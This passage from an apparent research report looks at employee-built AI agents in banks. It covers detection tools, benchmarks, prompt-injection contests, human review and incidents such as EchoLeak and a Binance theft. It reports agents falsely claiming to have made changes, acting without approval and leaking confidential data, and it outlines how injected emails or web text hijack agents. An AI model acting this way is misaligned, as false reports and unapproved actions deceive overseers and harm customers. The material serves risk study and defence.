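Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop, with 12 imitation agents and nine harmless programs. The imitation agents ran harmless commands and contacted AI services with invalid keys, so they sent no data. Three of the harmless programs behaved like agents, five did routine developer tasks, and one targeted a weakness found in an earlier version of the detector. The detector scanned three times during each test, which lasted about half a minute. Canale and Soulis ran the set five times and compared the detector with a list of known program names and with two rules based only on behaviour.

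| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behaviour rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behaviour rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

These results held in most of the five runs. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. When Canale and Soulis repeated the tests with administrator rights, it found 11.

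The perfect score overstates the detector's accuracy. Earlier versions missed four of the agents and raised one false alarm. Canale and Soulis corrected the program before the final runs, so those five tests show only that the corrections work. The sample is also small. A detector that wrongly flags a third of harmless programs could, by luck, flag none of these nine.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the tests scanned seconds after an agent started, while scans in normal use run once an hour. Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked on and off, and found it 15 times (38%). For some AI services, the trace that links a connection to the service disappears within minutes, so an hourly scan can easily come too late. The detector also missed all three agents in separate tests of its known limits.

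Agent Detector cannot detect agents that run elsewhere, such as on a personal device or an outside company's servers. It also leaves browser traffic to network controls. This is a large gap in its coverage of a bank's citizen developers. An agent that the credit analyst builds in Copilot Studio or a personal ChatGPT account runs on Microsoft's or OpenAI's servers, and her laptop shows only a browser. The detector is better suited to programmers, whose agents often run on their own machines.

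### Other ways of finding agents

Banks have several other methods, and most of them catch something that a scan of the laptop misses.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Use of known AI services through the firm's network | Personal devices, models that run on the laptop |
| Software inventory | Installed AI products | Home-made scripts, agents on outside servers |
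| Access-token review | Outside agents with permission to use the firm's email, files or databases | Agents that work from pasted text or uploaded files |
| Platform register | Agents on the firm's own platform | Agents built anywhere else |
| Amnesty | Whatever staff are willing to declare, including on personal devices | Whatever they hide or have forgotten |

The search for unapproved agents usually starts with network logs, which record a connection but not the program that made it. Canale and Soulis note that an approved application and an unapproved script look the same in the logs if both use the same AI provider. Following up on logs and related alerts also takes work. One of the Australian organisations had more than 1,300 alerts about data leaving its systems in one month, or about 60 per working day.

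An access token is a digital pass that a system issues when an employee lets an outside app use her account. If the analyst connects an outside agent to her mailbox, the bank's email system issues a token, and administrators can usually see it wherever the agent runs. Reviewing tokens is a good first step for a bank because it finds the agents that can reach its data directly. However, the review may show only the name of the product, not each agent that someone has built inside it.

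A platform such as BNY's Eliza can register agents automatically. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Trust OS* that registers are always incomplete and out of date when they rely on staff to fill in forms. They propose filling the register from the logs of tools that engineers use to monitor language models. That would find an engineering team's undeclared system, but a credit analyst is unlikely to have installed such a tool, so her agent would remain unregistered.

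An amnesty lets staff declare unapproved tools without punishment. It is the only one of these methods that can reveal the purpose of an agent on an employee's own phone, but staff need a reason to come forward. Explaining the rules may not be enough, since UpGuard found that employees who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. CIO Dive reports that security leaders did so more than the average employee. The Australian document-search systems were discovered because their builders wanted to share them, so a bank might get more declarations by offering to host and support any agent that staff register.

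### Whether an approved platform reduces shadow use

The usual argument for an approved platform is that people turn to outside tools because their employer's tools are worse or don't exist. Tearsheet's *Why banks can't policy their way out of shadow AI* makes this argument about banks, and says they often buy AI tools before working out what staff need them for. A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees also supports the argument. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 52% had approved tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. On this view, a bank that gives the analyst a good way to build her agent removes her reason to build it elsewhere.

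In Netskope's data, the share of AI users in finance who used personal apps fell from 76% to 36% within a year, while the share using company-managed apps rose from 33% to 79%. The share using only personal apps fell from 67% to 21%.

Netskope (2025) found that 83% of financial firms blocked uploads to personal apps, so some staff may have switched to approved tools because of the block. Others may have started using their phones instead. Several managers interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warned that bans have this effect, and said that approved tools reduce unapproved use but don't end it.

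The number of people using personal apps can also rise while their share of AI users falls. It fell over the past year only if the total number of AI users grew by a factor of less than 2.1. Netskope's 2025 report put regular users of generative AI at about 6% of finance staff, and the 2026 report put active users at 70%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that users of personal apps rose from under 5% of staff to 25%. The two reports probably define a user differently, since a twelvefold rise in AI users in a year is hard to believe, but the number could plausibly have doubled.

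Dynamic Business quotes a finding by the research firm Gartner that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI tools also use personal ones for work. This seems to contradict the idea that company tools displace personal ones. In Netskope's data, however, only 19% of people who use company-managed AI also use personal apps. Gartner's figure covers all industries and presumably includes phones and home computers, while Netskope's covers finance firms that monitor traffic. The true figure for banks is probably between the two, and either way many people use both kinds of tools.

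All of this concerns AI tools in general. For agents, an approved platform may instead increase the number of shadow agents, because employees learn to build them, as they did in BNY's month of daily lessons. An employee who has learned to build an agent at work, and then finds that the platform will not connect it to a database she needs, knows enough to try another product, which she might never have considered before the training. No study has measured how often this happens. Displacement could still occur, since the approved share of agents could rise even as the number of shadow agents grows.

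A bank could test this by opening its platform to some departments first and comparing how many outside agents hold access tokens in each department before and after. BBVA issued its ChatGPT licences in stages, so it may already have the records for a rough version of this test.

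## What controlled experiments show about these agents and the people who check them

BNY and BBVA publish figures on their employee-built agents but not error rates, so the best evidence on whether such agents work comes from experiments in simulated companies. In the experiment closest to bank work, current models completed between a third and just over half of the tasks correctly. Agents in other experiments disclosed confidential data, although a single sentence in their instructions could make a large difference. People who checked an agent's work missed many of its mistakes.

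### How often agents complete bank work correctly

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. The agents read account records, agreements and emails, then posted payments, updated records and wrote to customers. In half the tasks, they also dealt with a simulated relationship manager, who supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

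| Model | Passed, tasks without the manager | Passed, tasks with the manager | Tasks passed all eight times, of 50 | Tasks never passed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 42.5% | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 44% | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 1 | 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 36.5% | 1 | 8 |

The ranking is uncertain because there were so few tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol's 55%, for example, runs from 39.5% to 70%.

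In the tasks without the manager, agents made the right main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those 574 they did not complete the required actions.

Some of the errors would be hard to notice. One task was to divide $40,000 among three business partners. Gemini and Grok got the total right but the shares wrong in 15 of 16 attempts, so the accounts still balanced. No model passed a task that required calculating how much credit a customer had left for paying suppliers. In an attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent read how much the customer had already borrowed but left it out of the calculation. The credit analyst's agent could make the same kind of mistake with a covenant by omitting a loan from the debt ratio, and the result would look as plausible as the correct one.

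Agents also acted without permission. In nine tasks that required the manager's approval, they went ahead in 255 attempts. In 41 of these (16%), they had no approval or used an amount other than the one approved. Grok never did this. The simulation let agents pay before getting approval, so a bank could prevent this failure by having its software hold each payment until someone approves it.

Rupawalla, who works at Arcanum Labs, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Some of the tested models helped write the tasks, and two of them graded the attempts, although those two agreed on about 98% of the pass-or-fail grades. The experiment compares models only with one another, not with bank staff, who would presumably get some of these tasks wrong too.

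Scores are higher for customer service and similar work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as payments, travel and customer support. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, but averaged only 56% in customer support. The three researchers work at Salesforce, which sells software for this kind of work. Their tasks were probably shorter than the banking ones, since only 42% listed two or more required actions.

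Models have clearly improved since 2025, but it is hard to say by how much. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025), an earlier Salesforce test, found that leading agents succeeded at about 58% of business tasks when they received the whole request at once, and at 35% when they had to ask for missing details. Those tasks mostly involved finding the right answer, while the newer ones also involve changing records, so the scores are not directly comparable.

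According to *Era by Eon* (2026), simple questions about business data are now so easy for strong agents that they barely distinguish one from another. The researchers have added questions that depend on facts no document states. A credit analyst uses many such facts in her work. She might know that her team ignores a certain borrower's seasonal overdraft when it checks the debt limit, and her agent will get the debt ratio wrong unless she writes that down.

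Investment work shows a similar pattern. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to 220 expert-written investor queries. The system built by the researchers' own company, Samaya, scored 56.0%, and the best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%. The paper also found that the tools around a model strongly affected the quality of its answers. *Herculean* (2026) compared 30 combinations of model and agent software on trading, hedging, market analysis and auditing. A different combination came first on each task, and none was reliable on all four.

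### How errors build up

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time, because 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.6.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that runs repeatedly. If the analyst's scheduled agent has a 95% chance of a fully correct run each morning, it has a 36% chance of getting through a month of 20 working days without an error.

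The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never corrects itself. But agents correct some errors, for example by repeating a failed search, and errors tend to cluster in particular tasks. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-6.1 Sol, then with its 55% success rate it would have passed all eight attempts on fewer than 1% of the tasks without the manager. It did so on 32% and failed every attempt on another 20%. Grok was much less consistent. It passed 22 of the 25 tasks with the manager at least once, but none all eight times.

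A builder therefore learns less from one successful trial than she may think. When Grok passed one attempt at a task with the manager, it passed another attempt at the same task only about 44% of the time, compared with about 85% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An analyst who tries her agent once in the test tab cannot know whether its consistency is closer to Grok's or GPT-6.1 Sol's, but she could find out by running the same case eight or ten times.

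Even the best systems vary from run to run. When Banerjee and colleagues ran their test three times, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% but succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of the tasks.

### How often agents disclose data or make false reports

In 2025, Huang and colleagues asked AI agents for other customers' personal details, internal figures and company secrets, and the agents almost never refused. Adding instructions about confidentiality led to more refusals, but often made the agents worse at their tasks.

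Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran a broader test in October 2026. They gave 19 models 41 ordinary business requests, three times each, in a commercial simulator of products such as Salesforce and Slack. Each request contained something that could lead the agent astray, such as a confidential score next to the fact a customer had asked for. Software blocked every change the agents attempted, and people reviewed each run the grading code flagged.

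Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. In 249 runs, the agent tried to send sensitive data to the wrong people. Twelve of the 19 models gave a customer the company's private estimate of how likely the customer was to leave. Only 13 runs breached a stated policy outright, and almost all of those were attempts to delete records that the company had to keep.

The most common violation, in 290 runs, was a false claim, typically that the agent had made a change when the system had rejected it. The analyst, for example, would get a message that the loan-monitoring system is up to date when it still contains last quarter's ratio. She would need to check the system itself to discover the error.

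Every task contained a trap or checked the response to a similar but legitimate request, so the 40% does not estimate how often agents misbehave on an ordinary day. Most tasks also came with instructions that did not mention safety. When tasks included explicit prohibitions, Banerjee and colleagues found that agents violated them in about 9% of trials. The agents completed the whole task correctly in only 67% of those trials, so obeying the prohibitions did not ensure that they finished the permitted work.

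Newer models did better in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 22% of its runs, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 5. But Claude Sonnet 5, at 51%, did no better than the older Sonnet 4.5, at 48%. Results also varied by type of work, so a model's test results in one department of a bank may not hold in another. On refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 18 runs, while Opus 5.5 committed them in 12 of 18. Opus 5.5 did much better than GPT-6 Astra with confidential fields and misleading documents.

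The instructions matter at least as much as the model. *Trilemma* (2026) placed seven freely downloadable models in identical situations and varied only the confidentiality instruction. Personal information was disclosed by 71% of agents with no such instruction, 29% with a moderate one, and 1% with a strong one. This is encouraging for a bank with its own agent platform, which could add a strong instruction to every agent, but less so if each builder writes her own instructions, since many will not think to include one.

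### How often outsiders can take control of an agent

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The analyst's scheduled agent is exposed to this because it reads files that borrowers send.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public test held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and every model broke its rules many times.

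Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a harder follow-up competition held in late 2025. Attacks had to reach the agent through outside material and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign in its final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, again about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An employee who read only the agent's reply after a concealed attack would have no reason to suspect anything.

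These rates overstate the danger in one respect. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while a criminal writing to a bank usually has neither advantage. But a criminal can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

Future attackers may also be more capable than the human participants. OpenAI built an automated attacker and tested it against its GPT-5.1 model in a copy of the same contest. The attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

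The models in the 2025 contests are now out of date, but the organisers have kept repeating the later contest, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6, which suggest that direct attacks through the chat window have become very difficult. About 0.05% succeeded against the Sol version. Attacks through outside content still had average success rates of between 2.9% and 3.8%. Employee-built agents mostly face attacks through outside content, since their purpose is to read documents and messages.

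An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with a false statement alone, without giving it an instruction. Sadon and colleagues planted chat messages claiming that someone had reopened a customer's support ticket, although the official record showed it as solved. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Some employees would probably believe such messages too, but an employee who knows the system may be more likely to ask a colleague.

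### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Human approval is meant to catch an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this at Microsoft Research with a web-browsing agent (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, gave it three everyday tasks. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and check its work. The final result was wrong in 16 of the 31 attempts that didn't fail for technical reasons or run out of time. In a task about whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, it was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

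One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two. Reviewers who rely on the agent's account of its work will miss such errors.

The researchers then designed a better display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve participants used it to judge finished work. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With twelve people per study, the exact effects are uncertain, but reviewers evidently still need to check the result even when the agent's steps are clearly explained.

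Psychologists call the general problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two forms of it, following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag. The analyst would make the first error by approving a wrong debt ratio, and the second by not noticing that the agent had skipped a borrower.

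*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they held favourable views of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed skipped checks to limited attention and found that people skip them most when their workload is high.

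Professionals may do better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. When experts worked on a realistic version of their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. A credit analyst knows her borrowers and answers for the loans, so she is more like these experts. But studies in which people judge a set of cases may not predict how she would respond to requests from the same agent every day for a year.

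### Why approval becomes a habit

Suppose the analyst's agent proposes 40 entries a day, 99% of them correct, and a proper check of each takes three minutes. Checking a week's 200 entries would take her ten hours and turn up two errors. Accepting them all would take a few minutes and almost always turn out fine. The more reliable the agent is, the less each check seems worth the time.

A better agent can therefore leave as many errors in the bank's records as a worse one. If an agent gets 10% of its work wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of the work is still wrong after review. If a better agent gets 4% wrong but its reviewer has grown used to it and catches only 40% of the errors, 2.4% is still wrong. The catch rates are hypothetical because no experiment has measured how they change over months of use.

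*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files, so the user could not make an informed choice. Because these are reports of trouble, they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

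According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. That would reduce the analyst's 40 requests to a number she could check properly. But someone must decide in advance which actions are high-impact, and for an employee-built agent that may well be the builder. Relying on the agent to flag its own uncertainty is risky, given how often agents in the simulated company reported work they had not done.

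Requests that are easier to check would also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A request that shows the old ratio, the new ratio and the relevant line of the borrower's accounts is much easier to check than one that says "update record". The paper also reports that people rely less on a machine when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The analyst could decide first on a few entries each week, but doing so for all of them would mean doing the work herself.

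### What laboratory tests cannot show about thousands of agents

None of these experiments compares agents built by non-specialists with agents built by engineers, the comparison a bank with 20,000 builders most needs. Either group's agents could do better, since engineers are more likely to run repeated tests and limit what an agent can reach, while analysts are more likely to know the unwritten facts it needs. The experiments show that the set-up matters a great deal, since one sentence moved disclosure from 71% to 1%. In most tests the researchers wrote the set-up themselves, so agents in a real bank, where many different employees write it, could vary more than models do in a laboratory.

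Outside tests, people stop using agents that obviously fail, so those in frequent use are probably better than a random sample. But this removes only the agents whose failures someone notices. An agent that splits a payment wrongly could stay in use for months if the total still balances.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that a test result should apply only to one agent as it actually runs, with its particular model, tools, access rights and controls. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold. This makes sense, but testing many small agents this way would be a lot of work. A bank with 20,000 of them that ran 20 test cases on each would need 400,000 runs, and would have to repeat many of those runs whenever the supplier updated the model.

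Laboratory tests also examine agents one at a time, but a bank's agents share models, connections and access settings. Hsu and colleagues warn that a fault in a shared part would appear in every agent at once. If 5,000 agents each ran once a day and independently failed 1% of the time, the bank would have about 50 wrong results a day, scattered across departments. A bad model update could make all 5,000 results wrong on the same morning, but each analyst would see only her own agent's error.

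## What incident reports document

None of the best-documented public cases from 2025 and 2026 shows an employee-built agent taking a wrong action that harmed a bank or brokerage. In the closest case, an employee of a small Pennsylvania bank put customers' Social Security numbers into an unapproved AI app. The largest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in which the attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools during the attack. A closer case may exist in a court file or local notice that drew no attention.

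The table classifies the main cases by who built or chose the tool, whether it took actions or only answered questions, and whether harm occurred inside a regulated financial firm. The last three cases are weaknesses that security researchers demonstrated, with no known victims.

| Case | Did staff build or choose the tool? | Did it act? | Did harm occur in a regulated financial firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
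| Community Bank, May 2026 | Yes, an employee chose it | Unknown | Yes, exposure of customer data |
| Binance, October 2026 | Unknown who built it | Probably, under the attackers' control | A $6.3 billion theft, but from a crypto exchange, not a bank |
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | No, Microsoft built it | It could have sent data out | No known harm |
| ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, 2025 | Varies by company | It could have sent data out | No known harm |
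| Tenable's test of Copilot Studio, 2025 | No, researchers built it | Yes, it changed a price | No, the data were fake |

### An unapproved app at Community Bank

On May 5, 2026, Community Bank learned that someone had handled customer information in an AI app the bank had not authorised. The data disclosed included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that its parent company, CB Financial Services, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Community Bank operates in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia and is small by US standards. Its parent had total assets of $1.58 billion in early 2026, according to Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

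The filing omits the app's name, the number of customers affected and how the bank found out. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reported a month later that an employee had uploaded the data. The bank told Pape that it had reached the app's supplier before a model could be trained on the data. If so, the customers' details should not appear in a future model's answers, but the supplier still received the data, and customers have to trust that it deleted them.

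It is unclear whether the app was an agent or a chatbot, but the breach would have been the same either way, because the employee disclosed the data by uploading them. The credit analyst from earlier sections would cause the same kind of breach by giving her borrowers' files to an outside chatbot. An outside agent connected to her whole loan folder could cause a worse breach by fetching files she never meant to share.

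The parent company decided on May 7 that the incident was material, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, and filed its report on May 11. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first filing under the SEC's cybersecurity item to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack. The bank began notifying customers, hired outside security advisers and promised stronger controls and monitoring. Several law firms that bring class actions announced investigations. Some states let customers claim a fixed sum each without proving that anyone misused their data, so the eventual cost could depend heavily on the number of customers.

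So far the cost seems to have been small. The bank's parent company earned $4.3 million, or 80 cents per share, in the quarter of the incident, according to Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026). Without one-off costs, it would have earned 81 cents per share. That one-cent difference is roughly $50,000 across the company, and it may include expenses unrelated to the incident. But legal claims usually take much longer than a quarter to resolve, and the bank may have recorded some of its spending on the incident as ordinary costs.

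### The theft from Binance

The attack on Binance took five months. It began in June 2026 with an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

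*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the later steps, based on Binance's incident report. In September, someone posing as a project director at an invented company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

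By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or about 45%, had been frozen or intercepted. Binance promised to cover all customer losses. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026). The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

There is no public evidence that employees outside Binance's technology department built the AI tool. News accounts describe it only as internal, and the staff whose computers the attackers took over were engineers. Landymore's account does not suggest that code written by an AI failed. His headline attributes the theft to "vibe coding" (making software by describing it to an AI), but the only link he reports is that the first engineer wanted to install a coding tool, and Binance detected the infection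 on that engineer's computer.

The AI tool may not have been essential either. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal said it was the only new element in the attack. The other steps were familiar, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand the fake interviews. But his list of steps matches the other accounts. Attackers who already controlled one engineer's computer might well have reached his colleagues without any AI.

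Binance is not a bank. It does not take insured deposits, and bank examiners do not inspect it as they would Community Bank. A transfer out of a cryptocurrency wallet is also much harder to reverse than most bank payments.

The case still matters to banks because an attacker who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use the firm's AI tools. If the credit analyst shared an agent that uses her login for the loan-monitoring database, an attacker on a colleague's laptop could ask it for records that the colleague's own account cannot open. Human approval would not help if the approval request appeared on the same laptop, because the attacker could accept it. If the agent used each person's own login, the attacker would gain only the colleague's access. It is not known whether Binance's tool gave the attackers any access that the second engineer lacked.

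### Reports that concern other kinds of AI

Several other reports about banks and AI in 2026 could pass for evidence about employee-built agents, but they concern something else.

In October, South Korean authorities were investigating breaches at regulated financial firms in which attackers may have used AI. The breaches exposed loan systems and leaked customer data, according to *South Korea Probes Suspected AI Role in Bank Breaches* (Abdullahi, 2026). Any AI they used belonged to the attackers, not the firms. *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites* (Pape, 2026) attributes the breaches to ordinary security failures. The "loan agents" in that title are probably people who arrange loans, not software.

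The same month, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) presented such agents as a threat to online banking. That suggests the agents were logging in from outside the banks, perhaps on behalf of customers. A customer who gives an agent her banking password creates a serious problem that the bank cannot solve by supervising its own staff.

OpenAI's models carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, Crosman (2026) treats the intrusion as a warning to banks that use agents, but notes that it did not directly affect the financial industry. No bank employee had built the AI software involved.

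### Flaws in office assistants and low-code builders

Security researchers have also found weaknesses in the products that bank employees use to build agents. The best known is EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could have sent an email that led Copilot to leak information from the recipient's files and messages, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

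Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the announcement and reported that it had affected no customers. The weakness was demonstrated, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data. Microsoft based its report on its own records, which outsiders cannot check, although it is the company best placed to know.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. Text that an outsider submitted through a company's website could have led an agent to send customer records out of the company. The flaw was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. In response, Salesforce restricted the addresses to which agents could send data. Again, there were no known victims.

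The third example is closest to what an employee might build. In December 2025, the security company Tenable described a travel-booking agent that its researchers had made in Copilot Studio and filled with fake customer data. They instructed it to verify customers' identities, but still got it to reveal other people's card details and cut the price of a trip to zero. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates, which also let it edit the price.

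A credit analyst could easily make the same mistake. She might let her agent edit a borrower's record to update the debt ratio, without noticing that the record also contains the debt limit. Microsoft cannot fix this with a software update, because the product would be working as designed. The bank would have to restrict the agent to certain fields, or someone other than the analyst would have to check what it can change.

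All three security companies benefit from publicity about such flaws, and criminals may not be able to do in practice what a demonstration shows. Even in contests where people tried to attack agents, only about 3% of attempts succeeded. But Microsoft and Salesforce fixed the first two flaws, which confirms that they existed. One advantage of a common product is that Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer at once, while a home-made agent on an employee's laptop stays vulnerable until its builder repairs it.

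### Why few incidents become public

US firms have to report some incidents, but most of the reporting thresholds are too high or too specific to cover an ordinary mistake by an agent.

| Report | What triggers it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, cybersecurity item | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Everyone |
| 36-hour notice | An incident seriously disrupts a bank's operations or is likely to | The bank's regulator |
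| State breach notice | Exposure of certain personal data, such as Social Security numbers | Affected customers, and often a state official |
| FINRA Rule 4530 report | A brokerage concludes that it broke the rules in a significant or widespread way | FINRA |

The SEC's threshold leaves a company considerable discretion. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. As WSGR Data Advisor explains, the company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, rather than of discovering it. The SEC expects that decision without unreasonable delay, but a company that decides the incident is immaterial files nothing under this item. A bank a thousand times the size of Community Bank could expose the same number of records and reasonably conclude that the incident was immaterial. Banks and brokerages without publicly traded securities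 generally do not file these reports.

Banks must tell regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). This rule mainly covers disruption, and Community Bank's incident caused none. Under older guidance, banks should also inform their regulator when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information. The public does not see either kind of report.

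Suppose the analyst's scheduled agent enters a wrong debt ratio for three borrowers, so the bank fails to notice that one of them has broken its promise to limit its debt. A colleague finds and corrects the mistake two months later. The bank would probably not have to file any of the reports in the table, because no personal data left the bank, its systems kept running, and the sum is too small to matter to investors. If the borrower later defaulted, the bank's public accounts would show slightly larger loan losses but would not mention the agent.

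The agent might not appear in the bank's own records either. The Basel Committee sorts banks' operational losses into seven types, including fraud, system failures and errors in carrying out transactions. None is for AI. The analyst's wrong ratio would probably count as a data-entry error, and an upload like Community Bank's as a data breach. Under the committee's rules for calculating capital, banks can also leave out losses below €20,000. A researcher with access to a bank's whole loss database might therefore find few mentions of agents, even if agents had caused many of the losses.

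Examinations uncover more, but their results are mostly confidential. US banks generally cannot publish what examiners tell them. FINRA publishes disciplinary actions against named firms and describes other problems without naming anyone. According to PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations*, some brokerages let employees enter sensitive information into outside tools without clear restrictions. Some also had no process for escalating AI incidents, and some could not explain whether they kept the prompts and responses. A firm without those records may be unable to reconstruct or report what an agent did.

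Employees may also stay quiet about incidents. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects that a coding test infected his work laptop has to admit that he was looking for another job. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. A citizen developer with a shadow agent is in a similar position, because reporting the agent's mistake means admitting that she used it. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes, which would require very little of them.

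Large mistakes can stay hidden even when AI plays no part. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error before a third caught it, about 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment. No money left the bank, and the public learned of the error only when the Financial Times reported it in February 2025. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, according to an internal report that the newspaper saw.

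Public databases of AI incidents are incomplete. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news reports, so an incident that journalists never hear about will not appear there. Its entry on Community Bank, *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026), is an AI-generated summary.

### Whether harm is rare or unseen

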